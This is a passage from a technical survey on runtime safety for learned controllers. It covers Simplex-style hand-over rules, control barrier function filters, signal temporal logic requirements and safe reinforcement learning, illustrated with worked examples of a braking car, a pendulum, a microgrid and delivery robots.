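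Calculating dh/dt for the optimal controller's proposed command, and checking every command before applying it, removes the problem. With m = 2, the car brakes for 2.5 seconds and slows to 7.9 m/s before the hand-back. The optimal controller then gets two periods of acceleration before the rule stops it again. With m = 4, the car brakes for 3.3 seconds and slows to 3.9 m/s. The optimal controller then gets only three periods instead of four, because h falls faster as the car speeds up.

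Without hysteresis, a system can switch between the two controllers many times a second, which engineers call *chattering*. A car following another in traffic is prone to it. When the backup controller brakes, the gap grows, so the optimal controller regains control and closes the gap again. Chattering is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes.

Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues demonstrate chattering on a simulated pendulum in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. The desired input pushes the pendulum as hard as possible in one direction for two seconds, then in the other, then back again. The switching rule hands over to the backup at the boundary of the safe region and keeps it in control for 0.01 seconds each time. The pendulum stays within its limits, but the motor command jumps rapidly between two values.

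In a model that reacts instantly, control could switch infinitely many times in a finite time, which is known as Zeno behaviour. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the equations of motion may have no ordinary solution for such an input. Requiring the backup to stay in control for a minimum time rules this out. Too short a minimum still allows rapid switching, or chattering, while the optimal controller hardly ever runs if the minimum is too long.

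The basic algorithm of Abate and colleagues avoids repeated switching by never handing back control. They note that the system could reactivate the optimal controller once the machine is back in the backup's region. This is safe even if the controller is faulty, because the same check applies to its next proposal. A permanent hand-over makes more sense when the first rejected command suggests that something has broken, such as a sensor or a software module.

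### The microgrid experiments

Damare and colleagues tested their rule on a microgrid, a small power network that can run with or without the main grid. The controllers had to keep the voltage from a set of solar panels within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. The backup was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the load. The optimal controller was a neural network with four hidden layers, trained by reinforcement learning. They ran the microgrid, made up of the panels, a generator and a battery, in RTDS, an industrial power-system simulator, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

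To see whether the rule intervened too early, they replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the hand-over came after 127.4 periods on average, and a violation would have come after 130.2, a margin of about three periods, or 9 milliseconds. The mean voltage at hand-over was 0.4921 kilovolts, just below the limit of 0.4944.

They then compared the neural network with the droop controller in three versions of the microgrid. The network brought the voltage to its target band in 68 to 81 milliseconds on average, while the droop controller took 102 to 116. The rule never triggered a handover during these runs, so the safeguard did not reduce performance.

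Damare and colleagues searched for the network's rare failures with a gradient-based attack, which changes a starting state slightly in the direction most likely to make the network give a bad command. From 100,000 starting states in each of the three versions of the microgrid, they found 8, 6 and 5 states that made the network give an unrecoverable command. All 19 led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the switching rule in place.

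In every one of these cases, the optimal controller later regained control. The average time on the backup increased with m:

| Microgrid | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, connected to the main grid | 7 periods | 11 periods | 16 periods |
| Solar panels and diesel generator, isolated | 7 periods | 13 periods | 17 periods |
| Solar panels, generator and battery, isolated | 8 periods | 14 periods | 19 periods |

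The longest of these averages is about 61 milliseconds, so a brief intervention was enough to get past the states where the network failed.

The attack tests are good evidence that the rule can contain bad commands. They don't cover an attacker who falsifies the measurements the rule uses, since the runs started from real states in which the network made mistakes. If the rule received a false voltage, it could calculate a positive h for a state that was already unrecoverable.

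The guarantee also depends on λ, which Damare and colleagues calculated with an optimisation routine that searches for a local maximum. The barrier functions were polynomials with 41 to 92 terms, and for such functions a local search can miss the largest derivative, which would make the bound too small. There was no sign of this in the tests, but a proof would need a method that guarantees an upper bound.

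### Learning when to switch

Even an exact recoverable region can cause needless hand-overs, because it describes only what the backup can do. Miller and colleagues give an example with a safe home state, a second state and a violation. The optimal controller moves from home to the second state and back, so it never causes a violation, but the backup would cause one from the second state. A hand-over rule based on the recoverable region therefore never lets the machine leave home, and the optimal controller never runs. The stored-plan method of Abate and colleagues would allow the trip, because it can check the optimal controller's route back.

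Miller and colleagues try to avoid needless caution by learning the switching rule through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The program earns 1 point for every step on which the optimal controller is in control and receives a large penalty in an unsafe state. Future points count for less, because each step of delay multiplies their value by a discount factor q between 0 and 1.

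The penalty has to be so large that no amount of reward can make up for it. The most that the program could ever collect is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). In a model with n states, a fixed switching rule that is going to reach an unsafe state does so in fewer than n steps, so the discount reduces the penalty by less than a factor of qⁿ. A penalty of

1 / (qⁿ·(1 − q))

therefore gives every unsafe rule a negative total, while every safe rule has a total of zero or more. If the best possible total is not negative, the rule that achieves it is safe and uses the optimal controller as much as safety allows.

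This theorem is about the best possible rule, which reinforcement learning may not find. The penalty is also impractical for a large model. With q = 0.995 and a million states, it has more than 2,000 digits. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the maximum length of a training run, at most 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to a value of about 1,500. The argument then covers only violations within a run of that length.

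They compared the learned rule with one that predicts the set of states the optimal controller could reach. Over 100 random trials in each scenario, the optimal controller was in charge for the following share of the time:

| Scenario | Reachable-set rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
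| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither rule allowed a violation in these trials. The learned rule gave the optimal controller much more time in control in three scenarios and less in the other two. It took about 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while the reachable-set rule took nearly 200 milliseconds for the aircraft and 876 for the four followers.

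Outside the cruise-control scenario, the reachable-set rule checked only whether the predicted states were safe, not whether the backup could recover from them. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the learned rule would compare with Damare and colleagues' rule. The safety evidence is also limited, because 100 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

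A learned switching rule also reintroduces the problem the Simplex architecture was meant to solve. The networks had between 500,000 and 2 million adjustable parameters, and nobody had proved them safe. Placing a proven check behind such a network would restore the guarantee but would also bring back the needless hand-overs.

### Choosing among several backups

Extra backups can reduce needless hand-overs without giving up the proof. Jäger and colleagues gave their delivery robot two path-following backups. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster. The optimal controller keeps control as long as either backup could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the system hands over to the backup that passed the check on the previous step.

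During a recovery, the system may switch to another backup only if that backup has a shorter maximum recovery time and the robot will be inside that backup's proven region. The number of backups therefore limits the number of switches in a recovery, so the system cannot chatter between backups.

This restriction matters because switching between controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Adhikary and Dey use backups that run at different rates, and they allow only combinations of rates with which the whole system still meets the required decay rate.

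Jäger and colleagues hand control back when the robot enters a small ellipsoid around its path, with no minimum time. They tried shrinking the ellipsoid to 90% and 80% of its threshold to add hysteresis, but this had no systematic effect.

They tested the benefit of a second backup in 1,000 simulated runs for each setup. In every run, a fault reversed the optimal controller's steering for three seconds, and the robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path:

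| Backups | Mean distance from path at hand-over | Largest distance at hand-over | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only | 0.406 m | 0.601 m | 2.82 s |
| Fast only | 0.392 m | 0.656 m | 2.34 s |
| Both | 0.439 m | 0.706 m | 2.46 s |

With both backups, the optimal controller could stray about 12% further on average than with the fast backup alone, and recovery took slightly longer. The robot never went more than 0.982 metres from its path.

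These simulations used the same equations as the proof. On the real robot, predicting one 0.05-second period ahead was not enough, and the robot strayed 5 to 11 metres from its path. Jäger and colleagues then made the check stricter by predicting where the robot would be if the current command continued for longer. When they predicted 10 periods ahead, each backup on its own kept the robot within 1 metre of its path, but the two together failed in 3 of 43 interventions. The failures occurred when the system switched directly to the faster backup. With 15 periods, there were no violations and the largest deviation was 0.68 metres.

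The longer prediction provides a margin for effects the equations leave out, such as wheel slip. The researchers chose 15 periods by experiment, so the original proof does not show that this will be enough on another surface or at another speed.

### Correcting the command instead

A hand-over discards the optimal controller's command completely. A safety filter changes it only as much as necessary. With a control barrier function, the filter solves this problem in every period:

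minimise |u − u_opt|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and u in U

where u_opt is the command that the optimal controller proposes. If the dynamics are linear in the input, the barrier condition is linear in u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

For the braking car, the answer can be written down directly. With α(h) = γh, the barrier condition becomes

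u ≤ 5γh/v − 5

The filter reduces any command above this limit to the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. At h = 0 the limit is −5, which is full braking, so the car can always meet it.

With γ = 2.5, the filter intervenes sooner and more gently than the hand-over rule in the earlier example. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, it immediately reduces the requested acceleration from 2 m/s² to zero. Braking then builds up smoothly, to about 3 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and 4.5 m/s² after 1 second. The car ends up almost exactly 2 metres from the obstacle, having used nearly all of the available margin. The hand-over rule instead lets the car accelerate for 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s².

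In the same comparison in the pendulum study by Wabersich and colleagues, the barrier-function filter removed the chattering, and the input jumped only when the desired input did. Based on the published matrices, the filter's safe region covers about 19% of the permitted angles and speeds, compared with about 17% for the switching rule, so the difference in size does not explain the improvement.

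Other filters in the study had larger regions. One used the largest region that any admissible controller can protect, which took about a minute to calculate on a grid. It intervened less often than the simple switching rule, but its input still chattered a little. A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead had a large region and a smooth input, but it needed far more computation at each step. When it planned only two steps ahead, its region was small, and it changed the input more than any other filter.

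Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what an ideal filter would do given all future inputs. It overrode the desired input for the first 1.8 seconds and then left it alone. The practical methods all performed much worse than the ideal filter and fairly similarly to one another. They react to each command as it arrives, so they cannot move the pendulum into a good position early on.

Jäger and colleagues are more critical of barrier-function filters. They argue that near the boundary, small fluctuations in the measured state can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the filter chatter too. The pendulum simulation assumed perfect measurements, so it cannot show whether this happens. They add that if the dynamics are not linear in the input, the optimisation may not find an answer in time.

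### Filtering commands for a timed formula

A quadratic program with one barrier function does not directly handle a formula such as the air-to-fuel requirement, with its permitted two-second excursions. The filter by Baird and Coogan plans a whole sequence of inputs instead. At each step, it looks for the sequence whose first input is closest to the optimal controller's command, subject to these conditions:

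- The planned states follow the machine's dynamics.
- The formula holds at every step from one horizon in the past to the last steps of the plan.
- The plan ends in a *persistently safe set*, from which a known strategy can satisfy the formula forever.

The machine carries out the first input and the filter plans again. The persistently safe set ensures there is always a next plan, because if the filter finds nothing better, it can follow the rest of the old plan and then the known strategy. The guarantee therefore holds from any starting state for which a first plan exists.

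When a formula contains "or" or "eventually", the computer must choose between alternatives, such as returning to the range now or a second later. It represents these choices with variables that can only be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a *mixed-integer program*.

Baird and Coogan tested the filter on a double integrator, a system in which the input sets the output's acceleration. The output had to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, apart from the permitted excursions. They calculated the persistently safe set as the largest region in which some input can always keep the output in that range. The optimal controller always commanded maximum upward acceleration. With steps of 1 second, the filtered output stayed at 1.1 for two seconds, rose to 2.1 for two seconds and then returned to 1.1 for two seconds. The filter thus gave the optimal controller as much freedom as the formula allowed, whereas a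 rule that always kept the output in range would have prevented every excursion.

They also required that if the output had ever been above 1.3 for two seconds, it had to stay below 1.3 from then on. With a slowly varying input, the filtered output went above 1.3 only once, for less than two seconds.

Each step took about 0.01 seconds to compute when the four-second horizon contained 4 steps, and 0.04 to 0.05 seconds when it contained 16. Both are well within the time available, but the system had only two state variables and one input. Mixed-integer programs are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. Baird and Coogan say this limits the approach to short horizons and fairly simple formulas. Their program also requires linear dynamics, and the guarantee assumes no disturbances.

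### When to use each method

Handing over to the backup is better when engineers have a proven backup but no control barrier function that respects the input limits. It also suits machines with complicated dynamics or slow processors, because the check can be as simple as evaluating a polynomial or checking whether the state is in a stored region. If the optimal controller has crashed or is sending nonsense, the machine has no useful command to correct and needs another controller.

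A barrier-function filter suits machines for which abrupt changes are undesirable and the optimal controller is usually nearly right. For example, a passenger car is more comfortable if it brakes a little early than if it brakes fully at the last moment. The dynamics should be linear in the input, and the barrier condition must have a solution within the input limits. The mixed-integer filter is useful when the requirement includes deadlines or permitted excursions, provided that the system is small and linear and the control period is long enough for the solver to finish.

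Mixing the two controllers' commands can be dangerous. If the optimal controller steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight at it. Engineers therefore have to prove that both the backup and the mixture are safe.

A machine can also use both a filter and a hand-over. The filter makes small corrections as long as its optimisation problem has a solution, and the backup takes over if the solver fails or runs out of time. The machine must still be in the backup's recoverable region when that happens, so the system has to check every filtered command with the hand-over rule before applying it.

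## Using the formula and the barrier during training

The hand-over rule keeps the system safe even if the optimal controller keeps steering towards the edge of the recoverable region, but the backup then has to take over often. Engineers can reduce the number of hand-overs by training the optimal controller with the formula or the barrier function, so that it learns to stay away from the edge.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which Miller and colleagues also used to learn a switching rule. A discount factor q, slightly below 1, again makes later rewards count for less. Standard algorithms assume the *Markov property*, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and input. An STL score depends on the whole signal, so it breaks this assumption unless the learner also receives some record of the past.

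### What the learner has to remember

Suppose a car's only reward is the robustness of "always d ≥ 2", which it receives at the end of each drive. The car is now 20 metres behind another vehicle. If it has never been closer, closing to 3 metres would cut its score from 18 to 1. If it already came within 3 metres a minute ago, its score cannot rise above 1, and closing to 3 metres again would not lower it. The best behaviour differs between the two cases even though the gap and speed are the same, so the learner's input must also include the smallest gap so far.

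Engineers have four main ways to build a reward from the formula or the barrier function:

| Reward | What the learner needs besides the state | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole episode | The lowest margin so far for "always", the highest so far for "eventually", and more for nested formulas | At the end |
| Robustness over a sliding window | All the states in the window, which must cover the formula's horizon | At every step |
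| Penalty when h is low | Nothing, or a clock if the requirement has a deadline | At every step near the boundary |
| Potential-based shaping with h | Nothing, or a clock if the requirement has a deadline | At every step |

A sliding window works for short horizons. The air-to-fuel requirement has a horizon of 4 seconds, so a controller that acts every quarter of a second needs 17 readings. A ten-minute horizon would need 2,401. No fixed window is long enough for "eventually reach A, and after that eventually reach B" when neither step has a time limit. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) calls the window approach intractable for long horizons, and lists Balakrishnan and Deshmukh's structured reward shaping (2019) among the earlier methods that use robustness scores as rewards.

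Funnel-based control, another approach on their list, avoids storing the past because the learner needs only the robot's position and the time. A funnel is a region that narrows towards the deadline, like the shrinking disc for the robot that must come within 1 metre of p in 10 seconds. A reward can be based on the robot's margin inside the disc, 21 − 2t − |x − p|. After 5 seconds, the margin is 3 for a robot 8 metres from p and −1 for a robot 12 metres away. However, the designer must choose how fast the disc shrinks, and a fast robot that could easily have caught up loses reward for a slow start.

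### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is an automaton that runs alongside the learner, tracks progress through the formula, and calculates the reward. Bozkurt and colleagues build one from an STL formula by starting a timer for each deadline. The learner receives the list of timers as part of its state, so it does not need the full history.

In the worked example, a robot must eventually reach the region between positions 3 and 5, and from then on it must return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The machine treats positions near the edge as uncertain. It assigns a probability of 0.5 that the robot is inside when it is on the edge, 0.6 when it is 0.1 inside the edge, and 1 when it is at least 0.5 inside.

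If the robot may have left the region, the machine has to start a timer and also keep watching for later departures. It divides the probability of a departure equally between these two tasks. The reward is 0.1 times the total weight on watching and on timers that the robot has already met:

| Position | Watching | Timers running | Timers met | Timers missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the "always" part | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
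| 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

By the last reading, the older timer has reached 1.2, so the weight still on it counts as permanently missed, and the reward can never rise above 0.09 again. The robot was inside the region or on its edge at all three readings, so it lost this reward only because it stayed close to the edge.

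With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 0.1 at every step adds up to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller whose expected total is exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

A total slightly below 1 is much weaker evidence. Each reading clearly outside the region halves the weight on watching, so the timer for the tenth such reading has a weight of about 0.001. If the robot misses that timer's deadline, it violates the requirement but loses only 0.1% of its later reward. The reward therefore does little to train the robot to meet deadlines late in a long run.

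They tested the method on five simulated systems, including a cart balancing a pole, several robot arms and a robotic hand. A scaled horizontal position x had to go above 3 and later below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The full task also required x to come back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of visiting either target. For comparison, they trained controllers on ordinary robustness scores. These controllers either received the last 5, 50 or 500 readings or used a neural network with its own memory.

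On the task without the 30-step deadline, the reward machine quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and outperformed the other methods on every system except one robot arm, where the other methods were competitive. With the deadline, the other methods did much worse, while the reward machine stayed at or near the best possible rate. A version of the reward machine without the uncertain edges satisfied the formula about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

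These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show which part is responsible, because the reward machine changed both the reward and the memory. The proof also discounts rewards more slowly while a timer is running, whereas the experiments used the same discount throughout. The memory held at most 50 timers, and the machine counts any beyond that as missed.

### High scores for bad behaviour

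Suppose one controller has a robustness of 10 on 30% of its drives and −1 on the other 70%, while another has a robustness of 1 on every drive. Their averages are 2.3 and 1, so maximising average robustness favours the first controller, even though it violates the requirement on most drives. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and use average robustness only to evaluate the result.

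A simpler remedy is to cap the score. With a cap of 1, the averages become −0.4 and 1, so the safe controller scores higher. The uncertain edges in the reward machine have a similar effect, because the reward for a position deep inside the region is no greater than for one that is 0.5 inside.

Summing margins over time lets large margins offset violations. A car with a margin of 30 metres on 99 steps and −2 metres on one step scores 2,968. A car that keeps a margin of 10 metres for all 100 steps never violates the requirement but scores only 1,000. Capping each margin at 10 metres puts the second car ahead, but only by 1,000 to 988, so in this example the cap needs to be combined with a separate penalty for violations.

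Li and Belta's *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) discusses a related problem, which is that reinforcement learners often exploit loopholes in hand-written rewards. Calculating the reward from a formula spares the designer much of the work of writing one by hand, but the formula can have loopholes too. For example, a parked car scores 100 under the faulty speed formula that one of Dokhanchi and colleagues' participants wrote. A car with a top speed of 200 cannot score higher, so training on this formula could produce a controller that never moves the car.

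Extra rewards for good intermediate behaviour can also distract the learner. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a learner that must ride a bicycle to a goal and gets a bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, riding in circles may earn the most reward. A soccer robot with a bonus for reaching the ball may keep touching it instead of scoring.

The same could happen with a bonus equal to h. A car standing still 50 metres from the obstacle has h = 48. With q = 0.99, collecting 48 points at every step forever is worth 4,800. If the drive ends at the destination, a reward of 1,000 for getting there may not be enough to make the car move.

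### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such distractions. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a *potential*. When the machine moves from state x to state x′, the learner receives an extra reward of

q·Φ(x′) − Φ(x)

They proved that adding an extra reward of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other changes guaranteed to do so are multiplying the original reward by a positive number and adding a constant. They traced several known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form.

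The proof rests on a cancellation. Over a long run, the extra rewards add up to

(q·Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)) + q·(q·Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)) + q²·(q·Φ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)) + …

If the potential stays bounded, every term except −Φ(x₀) cancels. The total then depends only on the starting state, so the choice of inputs does not affect it.

Suppose the braking car uses h as its potential, with q = 0.99 and a control period of 0.1 seconds. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h = 8:

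| First input | h after 0.1 s | Extra reward now | Extra reward later, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5.19 | −2.87 | −5.13 | −8 |
| Coast | 6.00 | −2.06 | −5.94 | −8 |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 8.00 | −0.08 | −7.92 | −8 |

Shaping penalizes accelerating much more than braking in the first tenth of a second, but the totals are equal. The early difference helps the learner. A car that kept accelerating would hit the obstacle after about 2.2 seconds, and without shaping the learner would have to work out which of its 22 earlier inputs caused the collision. With shaping, it receives a penalty after the first input.

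The theorem also means that potential-based shaping can't fix an unsafe reward. If the original reward weights speed so heavily that crashing is optimal, crashing remains optimal after any amount of shaping.

If a crash ends the episode, the terms cancel completely only if the designer sets the potential to zero at that point. If the car keeps accelerating and the designer leaves h at its value after the crash, about −64, the final term adds roughly −51 to the total. This penalty may discourage crashing, but the theorem no longer applies.

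The theorem is about optimal policies, and real training usually stops before reaching one. Shaping can therefore still improve or worsen the controller that engineers end up with.

### Penalties near the boundary

A penalty for low h can make an unsafe policy score lower than a safe one that it would otherwise beat, which potential-based shaping cannot do. Whether this works depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut earns the car 50 extra points but keeps h below the chosen threshold for five steps. A penalty of 5 per step still leaves the shortcut 25 points ahead, but a penalty of 20 leaves it 50 points behind, so the learner should avoid it.

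Rare failures need much larger penalties. If the shortcut causes a crash once in 100 drives and only the crash carries a penalty, that penalty must exceed 5,000 to outweigh the gain of 50. Even a penalty as large as the one Miller and colleagues derived does not ensure that a neural network will behave well in states that were absent from its training.

Too large a penalty can also make the learner overcautious. A parked car is never penalized, so a learner that has crashed many times early in training may end up staying parked.

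### Training with a safety filter

Rewards don't keep a machine safe during training, because the learner has to make mistakes to find out how heavily they are penalized. Training on a real machine therefore requires a filter or a backup that is active throughout.

Li and Belta trained a simulated wheeled robot to visit one of two regions and then a third, while staying inside a channel and avoiding two moving obstacles. An automaton tracked which visit came next, and the reward was the smaller of the robustness of that next step and the margin for not breaking the rules. The logic they used has no deadlines, so the learner needed only one extra number to represent its progress.

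The experiments compared versions of the learner with and without a barrier filter for the channel. Some versions also had a guiding term that pulled the robot towards its next goal. The robot never broke the channel constraints during training with the filter, while violations without it became smaller as the learner responded to the penalties. The guiding term sped up early learning but made it less stable, because the term ignored the obstacles and the channel and the learner had to counteract it.

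All versions reached similar rewards by the end of training. Li and Belta then tested each in 20 trials with the filter on, and the versions trained with the filter succeeded more often. Those trained without it sometimes relied on leaving the channel to get round an obstacle, and they tended to get stuck at the edge when the filter stopped them. In one run, the nearest goal was outside the channel, and a robot trained with both the filter and the guiding term turned back at the edge and went to the other goal.

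*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists two open problems for learning with barrier filters: this kind of deadlock, and that the filter's conditions may have no solution. Li and Belta's filter also did not cover the moving obstacles because their motion was unknown. Avoiding them depended on the reward alone.

Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, also enforce deadlines during training. Their learner earns reward only for its main task of reaching and monitoring a goal region, and the filter alone enforces the STL formula. The filter's barrier function measures the margin in seconds, like the one by Buyukkocak and colleagues described earlier, but also allows for disturbances and moving targets.

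Suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 m/s, and a disturbance can push it back at up to 0.5 m/s. Its target is 9 metres away and can move at 0.5 m/s. With 10 seconds left, the filter adds the 5 metres that the target could move away in that time, so the robot may have to cover 14 metres at 1.5 m/s. This takes 9.33 seconds and leaves a margin of 0.67 seconds.

In one simulated task, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers in every 90-step window. Its satisfaction rate during training was 99.56%. The other task required the robot to reach two randomly moving targets on time, stay in each for 10 steps and regularly visit a charger. The satisfaction rate for this task was 95.2%.

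In most failures, the robot arrived late. When the robot's speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to satisfy, the filter relaxes the condition. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on the delay, but the bound depends on how far the filter relaxes the condition, so engineers cannot calculate it in advance. The proof also covers only robots whose velocity can be commanded directly. Every episode began in a state from which the robot could complete the whole schedule, so the satisfaction rates do not apply to other starting states.

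Both robots earned less reward than one trained without the formula because they had to keep leaving the goal region. By contrast, Cai and Vasile (2021), in *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, report that their barrier filter does not change which policies are optimal. The results differ because the rewards differ. Cai and Vasile give reward for satisfying a formula that includes the safety rule, and they assume this rule does not conflict with the rest of the task. Their filter therefore blocks only behaviour that would violate the formula anyway. Yüksel and colleagues use a reward that does not depend on the formula, so their filter may block the behaviour that earns the most.

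### Training with a backup

A cautious backup can keep the learner from discovering better options. If the backup always stops a robot as it approaches an obstacle, the robot stays safe but gets no experience of driving round the obstacle. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani et al., 2024) addresses this by adding a planner between the optimal controller and the backup.

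When the optimal controller proposes an input that would lead to an unrecoverable state, the planner searches five steps ahead for a better alternative. The backup must be able to recover the robot from every state in the plan. To compare plans, the planner adds the rewards over the five steps to the learner's estimate of later rewards. The robot carries out the first step of the best plan, or the backup takes over if the planner finds no such plan.

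The tests covered 13 simulated tasks, some of which required a robot to pass through gaps in rotating walls. The planner reduced interventions by 76% and increased the reward by 29% compared with the same method using only a cautious backup.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect recovery shrinks at least as fast as qⁿ, where n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With q = 0.99 and five steps, this factor is still 0.95, so the bound guarantees little reduction in the loss for such a short plan. The accuracy of the learner's long-term estimate matters more. In one task, a planner with a shorter horizon eventually reached the same performance, but looking only one step ahead did not work.

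Their planner averaged 0.4 seconds for each step on which it ran, too slow for the braking car's 0.1-second control period. They expect faster code to help. The safety guarantee also requires an exact model with no random disturbances.

### Crediting an input that the backup replaces

When the backup overrides the optimal controller, the system has to decide what to record as training data. Suppose the braking car is 45.96 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20.4 m/s, so h = 2.34. The optimal controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², but the backup brakes at 5 m/s² instead. A tenth of a second later, the car has slowed to 19.9 m/s and h is still 2.34. The studies above handle such cases in different ways:

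| Work | What the system records | What the record implies in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Belta | The proposed input and the actual result | Accelerating slows the car down and is safe |
| Yüksel and colleagues | The executed input and the actual result | Braking slows the car down, with no information about accelerating |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The proposed input with a large penalty, and the executed input with its actual result | Accelerating is bad here, and braking slows the car down |

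Recording the learner's proposed input treats the filter as part of the machine, which is consistent as long as the filter stays on. It also suits algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which Li and Belta used, because these algorithms adjust the probabilities of the inputs that the learner itself chose.

However, this kind of record can cancel the benefit of shaping. With h as the potential, the car's extra reward for this step is 0.99 × 2.34 − 2.34, or about −0.02. If the car had accelerated, h would have fallen to −0.53 and the extra reward would have been −2.86. The learner gets almost no penalty because the backup prevented the drop in h.

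Recording the executed input gives an accurate description of how the machine behaves. This works with algorithms that can learn from inputs chosen by another controller, such as soft actor-critic, which Yüksel and colleagues used. But the learner gets no information about what was wrong with the input it proposed, so it may keep overestimating that input and proposing it again.

Recording both inputs avoids these problems, so it is the best choice for a system with a backup when the algorithm can use such data. Engineers still have to choose the size of the penalty. They could base it on the value of h that the proposed input would lead to, which takes little extra computation because the hand-over rule already predicts this value. A proposal that would barely cross the boundary would then receive a smaller penalty than one that would lead to a high-speed crash.

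### Relying on the backup

Without a penalty for hand-overs, a learner may come to depend on the backup. If it receives the same reward whether it brakes itself or waits for the backup to brake, the reward gives it no incentive to learn to brake. The resulting controller could constantly drive at the edge of the recoverable region. It would be safe as long as the backup worked, but passengers would feel repeated hard braking, and any error in the backup's model would affect every drive.

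The results from Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a penalty for rejected proposals, together with good examples of recovery, can prevent this. After training, their controllers rarely needed an intervention. Li and Belta's tests show that switching the filter on only after training can also cause problems, because the controller has learned to use routes that are no longer available. Li and Belta kept the filter on in every test, so their results do not show how controllers trained with it would behave without it.

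It is therefore sensible to train with the same backup and hand-over rule that the machine will use in operation, and to give the learner a small penalty for each hand-over. The penalty should be small enough that the learner still explores near the boundary, where performance is often best. It does not have to be large enough to prevent every violation, because the verified hand-over rule provides the safety.

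### STL rewards and a verified hand-over in one system

Maderbacher and colleagues suggested in 2025 that their Simplex architecture could be combined with reinforcement learning. Reward shaping would guide the learner, and the architecture would keep the machine within its STL requirement during training. Existing systems have parts of this combination:

| Work | Reward from a temporal formula | Deadlines | Protection during training |
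|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Belta (2019) | Yes | No | Barrier filter |
| Cai and Vasile (2021) | Yes | No | Barrier filter |
| Banerjee and colleagues (2024) | No | No | Planner and verified backup |
| Yüksel and colleagues (2026) | No | Yes | Barrier filter |
| Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes | None |

The BarrierNet method by Liu and colleagues (2025) is also similar. It trains a barrier filter partly on STL satisfaction, but it corrects inputs instead of handing control to a verified backup. None of these systems combines an STL reward with a verified hand-over.

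Much of what a combined system needs already exists. Maderbacher and colleagues verify deadlines with a monitor automaton that has a clock for each deadline, and a learner could use these clocks as its memory. Their recoverable region shows only whether a state is recoverable, so reward shaping would need a separate number, such as the score of the predicted backup trajectory.

The recoverable region grows during operation as the system proves more states safe, so an input that triggers a hand-over early in training may be acceptable later. Penalties recorded earlier would then be out of date, and a learner that reuses old data would keep avoiding states that the backup can now handle. Engineers could check old records against the current region before reusing them, or compute most of the region in a simulator before training begins.

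## Allowing for wrong models, noise and learned barrier functions

The calculations for the braking car assume that it can decelerate at 5 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and it can decelerate at only 4 m/s². In the earlier example, the backup took over 45.96 metres from the obstacle at 20.4 m/s, with h = 2.34. Stopping from that speed now takes 20.4²/8, or 52 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s even though it passed every check.

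With the correct limit, the barrier function is d − 2 − v²/8. The car starts the example 50 metres away and moving at 20 m/s, which gives a value of −2. It was therefore outside the recoverable region before the optimal controller gave its first command, so no switching rule could have kept the 2-metre gap.

The mistake becomes visible only after the hand-over, when the car is already braking as hard as it can. The original h should then stay constant, but on the wet road it falls by 0.2 metres for every metre travelled and reaches zero after 0.6 seconds.

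### Shrinking the region by a worst-case bound

The most direct remedy is to add an unknown disturbance w to the model, limit it to a known set W, and require the barrier condition to hold for every possible value:

(∂h/∂x)·F(x, u, w) ≥ −α(h) for every w in W

*Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) points out that if w enters the dynamics linearly and W is a box, checking its corners is enough.

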